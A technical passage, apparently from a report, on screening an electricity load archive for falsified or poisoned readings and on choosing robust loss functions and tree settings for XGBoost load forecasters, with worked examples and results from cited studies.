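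Boosted trees assign each row to one leaf per tree, and the values of those leaves could stand in for the activations that trees lack. With 500 trees, the grid company could describe each of its 17,352 rows by its 500 leaf values and apply the same calculation to that table. The first trees mainly separate day from night, so the strongest direction would probably reflect the daily cycle. Using only later trees and comparing rows from the same hour of the day should make a trigger easier to see. None of the studies above tried this, so the company should first plant a trigger itself and check whether the planted rows rank near the top.

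Trees also allow a more direct search, because anyone can read the thresholds that lead to a leaf. A script could list the leaves in later trees that hold few rows and have large values, and note which lags lead to them. It could then write matching values into ordinary test hours and record how far the forecast moves. A rare event, such as a storm or a power cut, can produce the same kind of leaf, so a large jump is a reason to check the original readings behind that leaf, not proof of an attack. The search may also miss a backdoor spread thinly over hundreds of trees, as the effect of the single row in the health-claims model probably was.

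## Screening the series before training

Screening means searching the archive for false values and deciding what to do with them. The grid company should first compare its readings with other records, then examine the raw readings, and only then build the table and check its rows. Most of the effort should come before the features are computed, because a single false reading in the raw series affects 169 rows of the table.

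### Comparing the archive with other records

The simplest check is to compare the archive with an older copy. If the company saves a backup each month where nobody can overwrite it, any later edit to the saved readings appears as a difference, whatever its size or shape. This exposes a contractor or password holder who rewrites old readings, but not an intruder who makes a meter record false values, because every copy contains the same false values.

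Finding those requires a second measurement of the same load. Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, describe how the organisations that balance the US grid calculate demand in their areas:

demand = net generation − net exports to other areas

If someone cuts a demand figure from 1,300 to 1,170 MW without changing the other two figures, the equation is off by 130 MW. The grid company could similarly compare the sum of its 20 substation meters with the transmission operator's readings. This check would not detect a factory that changes its real consumption.

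Neighbouring areas have similar weather but different industries, so they offer a weaker comparison. In *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Dezvarei, Tomsovic and colleagues (2022) measured how closely the zones of the Texas grid resembled one another. Falsifying the data changed these measures, but no fixed measure was reliable across scenarios. Neighbouring loads may be more useful for checking readings that already look suspicious than for finding them.

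### A rolling median filter

A median filter compares each reading with others that should be similar. For hourly load, these could be the readings at the same hour on nearby weekdays, because the daily swing from 600 to 1,400 MW would hide most errors in a window of consecutive hours. With m for the median of the window, the filter computes

MAD = median of |y − m| over the window

score = |y(t) − m| / (1.4826 × MAD)

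MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A common rule flags scores above 3.

Suppose the 18:00 readings on seven successive weekdays are 1,290, 1,310, 1,280, 1,170, 1,300, 1,320 and 1,305 MW, and an attacker has lowered the fourth from 1,300 MW. The median is 1,300 MW. The absolute deviations from it are 10, 10, 20, 130, 0, 20 and 5 MW, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10 MW. Multiplying the MAD by the usual factor of 1.48 gives 14.8 MW, so the false reading has a score of 130/14.8 = 8.8.

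A limit of 3 standard deviations from the mean would not flag the false reading. The reading lowers the mean to 1,282 MW and raises the standard deviation to 51 MW, so it lies only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. No reading in a window of seven can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 3 would never flag anything.

The median filter fails when false readings fill most of the window. If the attacker also cuts the next three evenings by 10%, the median falls to 1,188 MW and the fourth reading's score drops to 0.7. A 29-day window would handle this block but adapt more slowly to the seasons.

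Slow ramps also pass the screen. The two-week ramp described earlier adds about 9 MW to each successive 18:00 reading, and the median rises with it. If the load were otherwise constant, even the reading at the top of the ramp would be only 19 MW from the median of the seven days around it.

An attacker who knows the rule can stay just below the limit, which in the example means cutting each reading by 44 MW instead of 130 MW. The filter is still useful, because the attacker has to alter about three times as many readings to remove the same total. *Forecasting* notes that skilled, coordinated attackers can avoid visible changes in the historical pattern.

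### Removing the trend and the season

Another way to find odd readings is to subtract the expected pattern and test what remains:

remainder(t) = y(t) − trend(t) − season(t)

The trend could be a rolling median over 168 hours, and the season could be the typical difference from the trend at each hour of the week. The company then scores the remainders as before, using their own median and MAD.

Which attacks the company can detect depends on how finely it defines the season. A separate weekly pattern for each month seems better than a single one for the whole year, which would make ordinary winter evenings look unusual, but each monthly pattern is estimated from few readings. Two years contain only about nine January Mondays, and an attacker who cuts the 18:00 reading on all of them makes the cut part of the expected pattern, leaving remainders close to zero. Cutting that reading on every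 January weekday takes about 44 changes, well within the budget of 100. The cut might still show as a dip between 17:00 and 19:00, unless the attacker smooths it over the neighbouring hours.

Ruggles and colleagues applied eight filters to four years of hourly demand from 54 US areas. They removed the most extreme values first so that these would not distort the later calculations.

| Filter, in order of use | What it flags | Hours flagged |
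|---|---|---|
| Negative or zero | Impossible values | 863 |
| Identical run | The third and later hours in a run of equal values | 3,861 |
| Global demand | Values at least 10 times the four-year median | 170 |
| Global demand ± 1 hour | The hours next to those values | 285 |
| Local demand | Values far from a 48-hour moving median plus the usual daily cycle | 671 |
| Double-sided delta | Spikes lasting one hour | 1,212 |
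| Single-sided delta | Runs of hours that break continuity and lie far from the expected level | 181 |
| Anomalous region | Remaining values within chaotic stretches | 1,773 |

Together, the filters flagged about 0.5% of the 1.9 million hours, and another 2.2% were missing. *Estimated hourly electricity demand profiles for each county* (2026) applied the same method to US load data and adjusted 1.5% of the values. The filters were designed to catch reporting faults, so they would probably miss many deliberate changes of 10%.

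Long blocks need a test for shifts in level. *A cross-sectional study of the temporal evolution of electricity consumption* (2017), which examined six commercial buildings, looked for such shifts with two four-day moving averages. A four-day block cut by 10% would create a gap of about 100 MW between the averages during and before the block. Weekends also create gaps, so the grid company might prefer seven-day averages, although these would shrink the block's gap to 57 MW. With either window, a constant bias of 20 MW would be hard to distinguish from a change in the weather.

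The most convincing false values are copies of real ones. An attacker could replace the load readings from a cold Monday with those from a mild Monday in the same month, which would keep the daily profile realistic. A search for pairs of days with 24 identical readings would find an exact copy, but the attacker could evade it by adding a few megawatts of noise. Comparing load with temperature is a better check, because the copied load would be too low for such a cold day.

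### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when altered readings are rare. Suppose 10 of the 17,520 readings are false, and a filter detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the true readings:

- real detections: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- false alarms: 0.01 × 17,510 ≈ 175
- share of flags that are real: 8/183 ≈ 4%

With 100 altered readings, the same filter would produce about 80 real detections and 174 false alarms, so 31% of the flags would be real. The filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% for half the flags to be real when only 10 readings are altered.

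A person could still review 183 flags in about 15 hours, at five minutes each. Automatically deleting or replacing everything flagged would be a mistake.

A second test reduces false alarms only if its errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same error rates and were fully independent, both tests would flag about six real detections and two false alarms. Two filters applied to the same load series would do much worse, because an unusually cold evening is likely to trigger both. Comparing the series with the transmission operator's record would come closer to independence, because a cold evening raises the load in both records and so shouldn't make them disagree.

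### Screening the rows

Once the company has built the table, it can look for rows whose values do not fit together. An isolation forest separates rows with random splits on random features and counts the splits needed to isolate each row. Unusual rows need fewer. The score is

score = 2^(−average path length / c(n))

where c(n) is the average path length expected for n rows, about 10.2 when each tree uses 256 rows. A row isolated after an average of four splits has a score of 0.76, and one that needs 10.2 splits has a score of 0.5.

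An isolation forest is poor at finding rows in which only the target is false, because their features look ordinary. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) compared eight ways of finding wrong labels in classification data. Isolation forests and local outlier factor, which compares the density around a row with that around its neighbours, were "largely uninformative" on most datasets. Detectors based on a classifier's confidence, including one that used boosted trees, generally did better, but none was best on every dataset. The grid company could make an isolation forest more useful by adding columns in which a false target would look unusual, such as the target minus lag 24.

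For a more direct test, the company trains the forecaster on part of the table, forecasts the remaining rows, and looks for large residuals. It must keep the rows it checks out of training, because a model that has memorised a false target shows almost no residual there.

The company should hold out continuous blocks of the series, with a gap of a week on either side. If it held out random rows instead, most of a four-day altered block would stay in training, and the model would learn the false level. Holding out blocks still won't reveal a cut that the attacker made in both Januaries, because a model trained on one year will predict the cut in the other.

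A single false reading often leaves two consecutive residuals of opposite sign. If someone cuts a reading by 130 MW, the residual for that row is about −130 MW. In the next row, lag 1 is too low, so the forecast is also too low and the residual is positive, at about 104 MW if the forecast changes by 0.8 MW for each megawatt in lag 1. A genuine drop in load that lasts several hours would not produce this reversal.

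### Accounting for uncertain forecasts

Large residuals are more common in hours that are hard to predict. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, adjust for this by dividing each residual by the uncertainty of the forecast:

score = |y − ŷ| / (u + σ)

u is the standard deviation of forecasts from models trained on different random samples of the rows, and σ is a second model's estimate of the usual error size for similar rows. Suppose a summer night has a residual of 60 MW with u = 5 and σ = 10, and a winter evening has a residual of 90 MW with u = 20 and σ = 40. The scores are 60/(5 + 10) = 4 and 90/(20 + 40) = 1.5, so the company should check the summer night first. On one simulated dataset, this score found 19 of 27 errors, while the plain residual found 6.

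False rows also distort the model used to find them. Zhou and colleagues therefore remove the 1% of rows with the worst scores, retrain, and test how well the new model predicts all the rows, including the removed ones. They repeat this with 2%, 3% and so on, up to a limit, and keep the percentage that gives the best predictions. If they tested only on the remaining rows, removing more would always look better, because the rows hardest to predict would no longer be in the test.

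In simulations with LightGBM where 10% of the targets were false and the errors were large, this procedure reduced the share of false targets among those remaining to about 5% in one setting and 2.6% in a simpler one. When the errors were a third as large, 8% to 9% of the remaining targets were still false.

The results on real data varied even more. In a genetics dataset with simulated measurement errors, the procedure reduced the share of false targets from 4.7% to 0.1% or less, but it removed at least 16% of the rows, most of which were correct. In air-quality data from a drifting carbon monoxide sensor, the share fell only from 5.1% to about 4.9%. The sensor result is more relevant to a load series because a drifting meter's errors can resemble a slow ramp. Zhou and colleagues say that no statistical procedure can detect systematically biased errors. This is true when the only evidence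 is the biased data, but a second meter could reveal the bias.

### What tests on boosted classifiers found

In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors of false labels on XGBoost classifiers. The detectors' scores came from the model being trained on those labels, early in its training.

| Detector | Score | Suspicious if |
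|---|---|---|
| LRT | Probability of the given label divided by that of the predicted label | Low |
| AUM | Score of the given label minus the highest score of any other, averaged over recent rounds | Negative |
| ConfCorr | Average probability of the given label, and how often the model predicted it | Low |
| Gradients | Largest absolute gradient | High |

This can work because boosting tends to learn the main pattern before the exceptions. On one dataset with 10% false labels, the model at first mostly predicted the true labels of mislabelled rows, then gradually switched to the false ones.

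Detection accuracy looked high, but it needs to be compared with the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing. The table shows the best result among the four detectors when the researchers swapped labels between particular pairs of classes.

| False labels | Flagging nothing | Adult (census) | Breast Cancer | Covertype (forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 83.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 82.9% |
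| 30% | 70% | 98.6% | 85.3% | 81.0% |

On the forest data with 10% false labels, the best detector was less accurate than flagging nothing. With 30% false labels, about 40% of the rows that AUM flagged had correct labels. Removing or relabelling the flagged rows reduced classification accuracy from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%. On the breast cancer data, removal raised accuracy from 90.4% to as much as 93.0%. Eisenbürger and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences may be due to chance. They recommend removing or relabelling fewer rows than the estimated number with false labels.

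In a load forecaster with squared loss, the Gradients detector would look for rows with large residuals. *ITBoost* (2026) criticises this approach because a large gradient can come from a false label or from a valuable, difficult example. It instead proposes a trust score for each row's gradient, arguing that the errors of rows with false labels fluctuate more during training.

Later research has not settled whether a model must leave out the rows it checks. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that leaving rows out did not consistently help. For most methods, scores from ordinary training worked better, and averaging predictions over all of training was a reliable choice. The grid company could rank the rows by their average residual over the boosting rounds and compare that ranking with the one from left-out rows. All of these studies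 except the one by Zhou and colleagues concern classification, and none tested a table of lagged readings.

### Detectors trained on contaminated data

Many detectors learn what normal data look like, so false values in the training data can teach them to accept an attack as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with data from a water-treatment testbed. For most detectors, the data had about 450,000 samples with 44 features, and 12% of the samples came from attacks.

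They trained 11 detectors on normal samples and then repeated the training with three forms of contamination:

- random injection, which added randomly chosen attack samples to the normal ones
- similarity-targeted injection, which added the attack samples closest to the centre of the normal data
- feature noise, which added small random errors to some normal samples

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal training pool. Ozbek and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

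| Detector | Basis of its score | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence of 30 samples | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
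| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one sample | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Error after reducing the data to their main directions | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detection | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
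| Cluster-based detection | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

With only 1% random injection, the F1 score fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 for local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.335 for nearest neighbours and from 0.874 to 0.305 for angle-based detection. The isolation forest's score did not fall even in its worst case, but it had already missed 42% of attacks before the injection.

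How the detectors work partly explains the difference. A nearest-neighbour detector stops flagging an attack once its training data contains five similar attack samples. Each tree in the isolation forest uses 256 samples. At 1% contamination, only two or three of these would be attack samples, too few to make attacks look common.

The experiment may overstate how badly the neighbour-based methods fail, because the researchers split the samples at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. Moments from the same attack could therefore appear in both the injected data and the test data. Similarity-targeted injection did less harm at low rates, but it severely affected the neighbour-based methods at 10%. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but its typical size was only 0.15 standard deviations, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a persistent 10% change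 in load.

Ozbek and colleagues set every detector's alarm threshold on clean validation data with correct labels. A forecaster who distrusts the whole archive has no such data. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a statistical test based on their score found 71% of large errors when its training and calibration data were clean, but 5% when 10% of those data were contaminated. The grid company should therefore set its thresholds on the verified months if it can, even if they cover only one season.

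The water data also contained far more attacks than a load archive is likely to. The isolation forest's clean results imply a false alarm rate of about 0.12%. At the same rates, in a load archive with 10 false readings among 17,520, it would find about six and raise about 21 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct.

### What to do with flagged readings

If a second record shows that a flagged reading is false, the company should correct it from that record. It can delete or impute the other flagged readings, mark them as missing, or lower the weights of their rows.

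Deleting flagged readings removes more data than the readings themselves. If the company dropped every row that uses any of the 183 flagged readings, it could lose about 83% of the table. It would lose about 24% if it dropped only the rows where a flagged reading is the target or a lag. It must also keep the timestamps in place, because closing the gaps would make lag 24 refer to the wrong hour.

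Marking flagged readings as missing avoids most of this loss. XGBoost and LightGBM accept missing feature values and learn which branch to use for them at each split. Only the rows with a missing target, about 1% of the table, must be dropped, and the rolling mean can use the remaining readings. But if most flags fall on cold evenings, the trees may learn to predict high load when a lag is missing, which would distort forecasts when a meter fails in summer.

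Imputation replaces a reading with an estimate. Ruggles and colleagues computed their estimates by regression on the load in the hours before and after, the usual load for that hour and season, and the load in other areas. They tested the method by hiding plausible values and estimating them, and the average error was 3.5%.

Imputation's average error of 3.5% is smaller than a 10% falsification, but imputing every flagged reading would still increase the total error. Ten readings that are each 10% wrong contain 100 percentage points of error. Replacing all 183 flagged readings would leave an average error of 3.5% in each, and two false readings would remain undetected, for a total of about 660 points. The forecasts might still improve, because imputation errors tend to cancel out, while the attacker's errors are all in the same direction.

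The company should not fill gaps with its own forecasts, because its model would then train on its own output and could preserve an existing bias. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, fills gaps this way for some regional totals, which is reasonable for statistics.

Lowering the weights of flagged rows reduces their effect without removing them. In a leaf of 20 rows where one target is 100 MW too high, giving the false row a weight of 0.1 reduces the eventual shift in the leaf's prediction from 5 to about 0.5 MW. This weight has no effect on later rows that contain the false reading as a lag, so those rows need lower weights too.

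All four methods can harm the model if they flag true readings. In the earlier median-filter example, suppose the fourth evening had a true load of 1,400 MW because of a cold snap. Its score would be 4.3, almost the same as the 4.4 of an evening whose load an attacker had cut by 5%. Removing such cold-snap evenings lowers the highest load the model can forecast, which is also the aim of an attacker who wants low winter forecasts.

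The EIA avoids flagging real peaks by treating values as anomalous only if they are missing, negative, zero or at least 1.5 times the past maximum. It does this because rare peaks determine how much generating capacity the grid needs. For the grid company, the upper limit would be 2,100 MW. This rule would keep the data from every cold snap but would also accept every 10% cut. Ruggles and colleagues' stricter filters occasionally flagged true peaks and troughs during rapid changes in the weather.

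A practical compromise is to review extreme readings by hand, check them against temperature and the transmission operator's record, and keep the unexplained ones at a reduced weight. The company can measure how much its screening harms forecasts by screening both the original archive and the copy it altered for testing. If forecasts for cold evenings get worse after it screens the original, the thresholds are probably too strict.

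## Choosing a loss function and tree settings that limit the damage

Screening will miss some false values. The loss function, which sets each row's gradient, and tree settings such as leaf size and λ affect how far those values move the forecasts. The company can change the loss function and the tree settings without knowing which readings are false.

### Four loss functions

The table gives four losses in terms of the residual r = y − ŷ, with their first and second derivatives with respect to the forecast (g and h). The constants b and c set how large a residual must be before the loss treats it as unusual.

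| Loss | Penalty | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½r² | −r | 1 |
| Huber, r within ±b | ½r² | −r | 1 |
| Huber, r outside ±b | b × (size of r − b/2) | −b if r is positive, b if negative | 0 |
| Pseudo-Huber | b² × [√(1 + (r/b)²) − 1] | −r/√(1 + (r/b)²) | 1/(1 + (r/b)²)^1.5 |
| Tukey, r within ±c | c²/6 × [1 − (1 − (r/c)²)³] | −r × (1 − (r/c)²)² | (1 − (r/c)²) × (1 − 5(r/c)²) |
| Tukey, r outside ±c | c²/6 | 0 | 0 |

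With squared loss, the gradient grows with the error. Huber loss caps the gradient at b. Pseudo-Huber loss, which is built into XGBoost with b = 1, is a smooth version of Huber loss. With Tukey's loss, the gradient rises with the error and then falls to zero at c, so errors larger than c have no effect.

In the earlier leaf of 20 rows, 19 residuals are 0 and a false target makes the other one 100 MW. With squared loss and λ = 1, the leaf value before applying the learning rate is 100/21 = 4.76 MW. With pseudo-Huber loss, b = 1 and the same λ, the false row has g = −0.99995 and h = 0.000001, while the other rows have g = 0 and h = 1. The leaf value is then 0.99995/(19 + 1), or about 0.05 MW. If later trees keep these rows together, the total shift levels off at about 0.05 MW, compared with 5 MW under squared loss.

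### Matching b to the size of ordinary errors

A threshold of 1 MW is far too low for this company. If its forecasts are typically wrong by 25 MW, nearly every true row has an error beyond the point where the gradient stops growing, so the fit depends mostly on how many rows lie above and below the forecast.

Very small second derivatives can also prevent XGBoost from creating a leaf. XGBoost's parameter documentation defines the minimum child weight as the smallest sum of second derivatives that a leaf may have, and its default is 1. Under squared loss, this allows a leaf of one row. Suppose the company uses pseudo-Huber loss with b = 1, starts from a prediction of 1,000 MW and has loads spread evenly between 600 and 1,400 MW. The second derivatives for the 4,338 hours above 1,200 MW then sum to only 0.0002, so the first tree cannot give those peak hours their own leaf.

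In the XGBoost GitHub discussion *Poor out-of-sample accuracy with reg:absoluteerror*, a commenter described the same symptom. On a small random dataset, pseudo-Huber loss gave very small second derivatives, which limited the step size. The commenter suggested that an adjustable slope would help considerably.

A common choice for Huber's b is 1.345 times the typical size of an ordinary error, which is about 34 MW here. The second derivatives for the peak hours then sum to about 8, which is enough to form a leaf. A company that cannot change b in its software can divide all targets by 34 before training and multiply the forecasts by 34 afterwards. If γ = 0, this produces the same trees as setting b to 34.

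The next table shows the value of the 20-row leaf, before it is multiplied by the learning rate, for two sizes of false target. Tukey's c is 4.685 times the typical error, or 117 MW.

| Loss | Error of 100 MW | Error of 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4.76 MW | 47.6 MW |
| Pseudo-Huber, b = 1 MW | 0.05 MW | 0.05 MW |
| Pseudo-Huber, b = 34 MW | 1.61 MW | 1.70 MW |
| Tukey, c = 117 MW | 0.38 MW | 0 |

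A sensible b therefore gives up some protection against the smaller error but still prevents a very large one from doing much more harm. However, a robust loss cannot distinguish a false target from a rare true one. A true load 100 MW above the forecast on a cold evening gets the same reduced gradient as a falsified reading, so forecasts for extreme hours may get worse.

### Robust versions of XGBoost

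Aragón Mladosich and Croux built four robust versions of XGBoost by supplying their own formulas for g and h. The simplest, M-XGBoost, divides every residual by a fixed scale σ₀ before applying a Huber loss ρ:

M-loss = σ₀² × sum of ρ(r/σ₀)

The scale is 1.48 times the median absolute deviation of the targets. To get the derivatives, write ψ for the slope of ρ and ψ′ for the slope of ψ. Raising the forecast by one unit lowers r by one unit, so each differentiation brings in a factor of −1/σ₀:

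g = −σ₀ × ψ(r/σ₀)

h = ψ′(r/σ₀)

The two minus signs in h cancel, but the paper prints h with a minus sign. This appears to be a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's remark that h = 1 under squared loss. Code for this loss should use the positive sign. With the negative sign, a leaf of 20 rows under squared loss would have H = −20, and the correction would go in the wrong direction.

The scale in M-XGBoost measures how much the load varies, not how wrong the forecasts are, so it can be far too large. S-XGBoost avoids this by recomputing the scale from the residuals in every round and making it the quantity to minimise:

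S-loss = ½ × n × σ², where σ satisfies: average of ρ(r/σ) = κ

Here n is the number of rows, ρ is Tukey's loss with c = 1.548 and κ is 0.2. With these constants, σ can withstand arbitrary errors in almost half of the rows. The gradient of a row is

g = −n × σ × ψ(r/σ)/A, where A is the sum of (r/σ) × ψ(r/σ) over all rows

But with such a small c, the loss also gives less weight to many true rows and fits clean data less accurately. τ²-XGBoost keeps the same σ but minimises a scale based on a wider Tukey function, which makes better use of the true rows.

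MM-XGBoost separates the two tasks:

1. Train S-XGBoost for 50 rounds to get a robust forecast, and estimate the scale of its residuals.
2. Fix that scale, start from that forecast, and train for 50 more rounds with a Tukey M-loss whose c is 4.685.

Aragón Mladosich and Croux compared these versions in the simulation behind the earlier squared-loss figures, with 700 training rows and one-split trees. Every model started from the median target and used 100 trees, with XGBoost's default learning rate (0.3), λ (1) and minimum child weight (1). The next table shows the root mean squared error with 10 features and 5% of the rows altered.

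| Version | Clean | False targets | Good leverage points | Bad leverage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1.27 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 2.58 |
| Pseudo-Huber, b = 1 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 4.91 | 5.45 |
| M-XGBoost | 1.28 | 1.29 | 9.08 | 10.03 |
| S-XGBoost | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| τ²-XGBoost | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| MM-XGBoost | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

Bad leverage points doubled the error under squared loss and raised it more than fourfold under pseudo-Huber loss, but barely affected MM-XGBoost. The gap widened when 20% of the rows were altered. In the following table, the 10-feature columns use the same simulated relation as above, and the 100-feature columns use a different one.

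| Version | 10 features, clean | 10 features, false targets | 10 features, bad leverage | 100 features, clean | 100 features, false targets | 100 features, bad leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1.29 | 7.26 | 8.28 | 1.68 | 12.28 | 4.09 |
| Pseudo-Huber, b = 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 23.63 | 2.71 | 2.37 | 4.82 |
| M-XGBoost | 1.30 | 1.31 | 12.95 | 1.71 | 2.18 | 3.44 |
| S-XGBoost | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.44 | 3.61 | 3.57 | 2.77 |
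| τ²-XGBoost | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| MM-XGBoost | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

The 100-feature results also show that a badly chosen b can increase error. On clean data, pseudo-Huber loss with b = 1 had an error of 2.71, compared with 1.71 for M-XGBoost, whose threshold depends on the spread of the targets. That rule can also increase error. In another clean test, M-XGBoost had an error of 2.28, compared with 1.12 for squared loss.

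In Aragón Mladosich and Croux's simulations, MM-XGBoost is clearly the safest choice when features may be extreme, but a simpler loss can do as well or better when only the targets are false. They conclude more broadly that MM-XGBoost consistently beats the alternatives on contaminated data and loses little on clean data, but their full results are less uniform. In one test with 10 features and 5% false targets, the error was 1.62 with pseudo-Huber loss and 1.89 with MM-XGBoost. On clean data in the same setting, it was 1.60 with squared loss and 1.90 with MM-XGBoost. With 400 features and only 300 training rows, the clean error was 2.09 with squared loss and 2.98 with MM-XGBoost.

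The simulations do not reproduce the mixture of both problems found in a load table. The simulated rows are independent, whereas one false load reading affects 169 related rows. The reading is the target or a lag in 26 of those rows and enters the other 143 only through the rolling mean. The simulations also altered rows at random, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the loss. The figures apply only to XGBoost with one-split trees and exact split search, not to LightGBM, which was less robust to outliers in the exploratory runs.

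### Why pseudo-Huber loss can do worse than squared loss

Aragón Mladosich and Croux report that a loss designed to resist outliers doubled the harm from leverage points, but they do not test why. A likely cause is that XGBoost's minimum child weight stops the trees from separating the extreme rows.

The altered rows in the simulation have features around 10 instead of around 1. In the 10-feature example, features of 10 give a target of about 500, while ordinary targets lie between 0 and about 10. Suppose 35 of the 700 rows have residuals of 500 and the other 665 have residuals of 0. Under squared loss, a single split puts the 35 rows in their own leaf, and later trees can fit them without affecting the rest.

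Under pseudo-Huber loss with b = 1, the second derivatives of those 35 rows sum to about 0.0000003. XGBoost refuses the leaf because the sum is below 1. The best split it will accept adds one ordinary row, with h = 1, to the 35 extreme ones. The leaf value is then

0.3 × 35/(1 + 1) = 5.25

The ordinary row's forecast was correct and is now 5.25 too high. At that error, its second derivative is only 0.007, so the next tree must add another ordinary row to reach the minimum. That tree raises the forecast of both ordinary rows by about 5.1. More ordinary rows join in later rounds, until their gradients cancel those of the extreme rows.

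*Gradient and Newton Boosting for Classification and Regression* (2018) supports part of this explanation. It argues that the raw number of rows in a leaf is not meaningful when the algorithm weights rows by their second derivatives, and proposes setting the minimum leaf size as an equivalent number of weighted rows. The good performance of the Tukey-based versions also fits the explanation. Residuals as large as 500 have zero gradient under the Tukey loss, so the extreme rows do no harm even if they share a leaf.

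Other results fit this explanation less well. M-XGBoost uses Huber loss, which has a second derivative of exactly zero for extreme rows, and it has a larger cap on the gradient. Under this explanation, it should therefore do worse than pseudo-Huber loss. It did with 5% of the rows altered, but not with 20%. On a different simulated relation with bad leverage points, pseudo-Huber loss had a lower error than squared loss (2.39 compared with 2.77). The explanation is therefore an inference, which could be tested directly by repeating the experiment with the minimum child weight set to zero and checking whether the error falls.

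If the explanation is right, the danger in a load archive comes mainly from long runs of absurd values. A meter that reports ten times the true load for a day creates rows in which both the lags and the target are extreme. The 2,100 MW limit in the earlier screening example would remove these rows, leaving only smaller errors for pseudo-Huber loss to handle.

The same minimum can also stop XGBoost from memorising a false target. With b = 34 MW, a false target with a residual of 100 MW has a second derivative of 0.03, which is too small for XGBoost to give that row its own leaf.

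### Negative second derivatives in Tukey's loss

Tukey's h is negative when the residual is between 0.45c and c, and falls as low as −0.8. In stage two of MM-XGBoost, this range is about 2.1 to 4.7 times the scale. XGBoost's leaf formula requires H + λ to be positive. If H + λ is negative, the formula gives the maximum of the parabola it is meant to minimise.

Suppose the robust loss has a scale of 25 MW and a leaf contains 20 rows, 10 with a residual of 0 and 10 with a residual of 91 MW. Each 91 MW row has a gradient of −14.5 and a second derivative of −0.8, so G = −145 and H = 10 − 8 = 2. With λ = 1, the leaf value before the learning rate is 145/3 = 48 MW. Squared loss would give 43 MW, so the robust loss makes the larger correction.

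In a leaf with 8 residuals of zero and 12 of 91 MW, H is −1.6 and the formula gives a correction of about −290 MW, although no row needs a lower forecast. The default minimum child weight rules out any split that would create this leaf, so setting the minimum to zero with Tukey's loss is unsafe without another safeguard. One option is to replace h with −g/r, which equals (1 − (r/c)²)² and is never negative. In the 10-and-10 leaf, this gives a correction of 145/12.6 = 11.5 MW. Aragón Mladosich and Croux supply the true second derivatives, so their results don't show how well this substitute would work.

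### An attacker who knows the loss

A robust loss limits the influence of each false target, but an attacker can still shift the forecasts by using many of them. In the earlier attack, 100 evening readings are each 130 MW too low and share leaves with 160 true ones. Squared loss lowers the forecasts for those evenings by 50 MW. Ignoring ordinary noise in the residuals, pseudo-Huber loss with b = 34 MW lowers them by about 25 MW. With Tukey's loss and c = 117 MW, the false rows have no effect, provided the forecasts start near the true values.

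An attacker who knows about Tukey's loss would make smaller changes. The gradient is largest for a residual of 52 MW, so the most harmful cut is about 74 MW, which lowers the forecasts by about 22 MW and leaves a residual of 52 MW. Either robust loss therefore roughly halves the damage from a well-designed attack, which is worthwhile but much less than the simulations with random outliers suggest.

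Robust losses also fail when false rows outnumber true ones in a leaf. The leaf's prediction then fits the false rows, and the true ones are treated as outliers. If the company added a feature that singled out January evenings, lowering about 44 readings could have this effect. A backdoor has a similar advantage, because the trees can split on its trigger and put the poisoned rows in a leaf with few others.

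### The two-stage idea before XGBoost

MM-XGBoost adapts RRBoost, which Ju and Salibián-Barrera (2020) developed in *Robust Boosting for Regression Problems*. They designed it for ordinary gradient boosting, which uses only first derivatives. Like MM-XGBoost, RRBoost minimises a robust scale and then refines the forecast with a wider Tukey loss, but it has a different starting point.

Ju and Salibián-Barrera found that starting from the median target can fail when targets vary widely. True rows far from the median have large residuals, so Tukey's loss may give them zero gradient, in which case the model never learns them. If loads were spread evenly between 600 and 1,400 MW and the model started from 1,000 MW, the S-loss would give an hour of 1,400 MW only about 3% of the weight of an hour near 1,000 MW. RRBoost therefore begins with a small tree fitted by minimizing absolute error, which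 already separates high-load hours from low-load ones. MM-XGBoost starts from the median, so the grid company should check how well the model learns the peaks.

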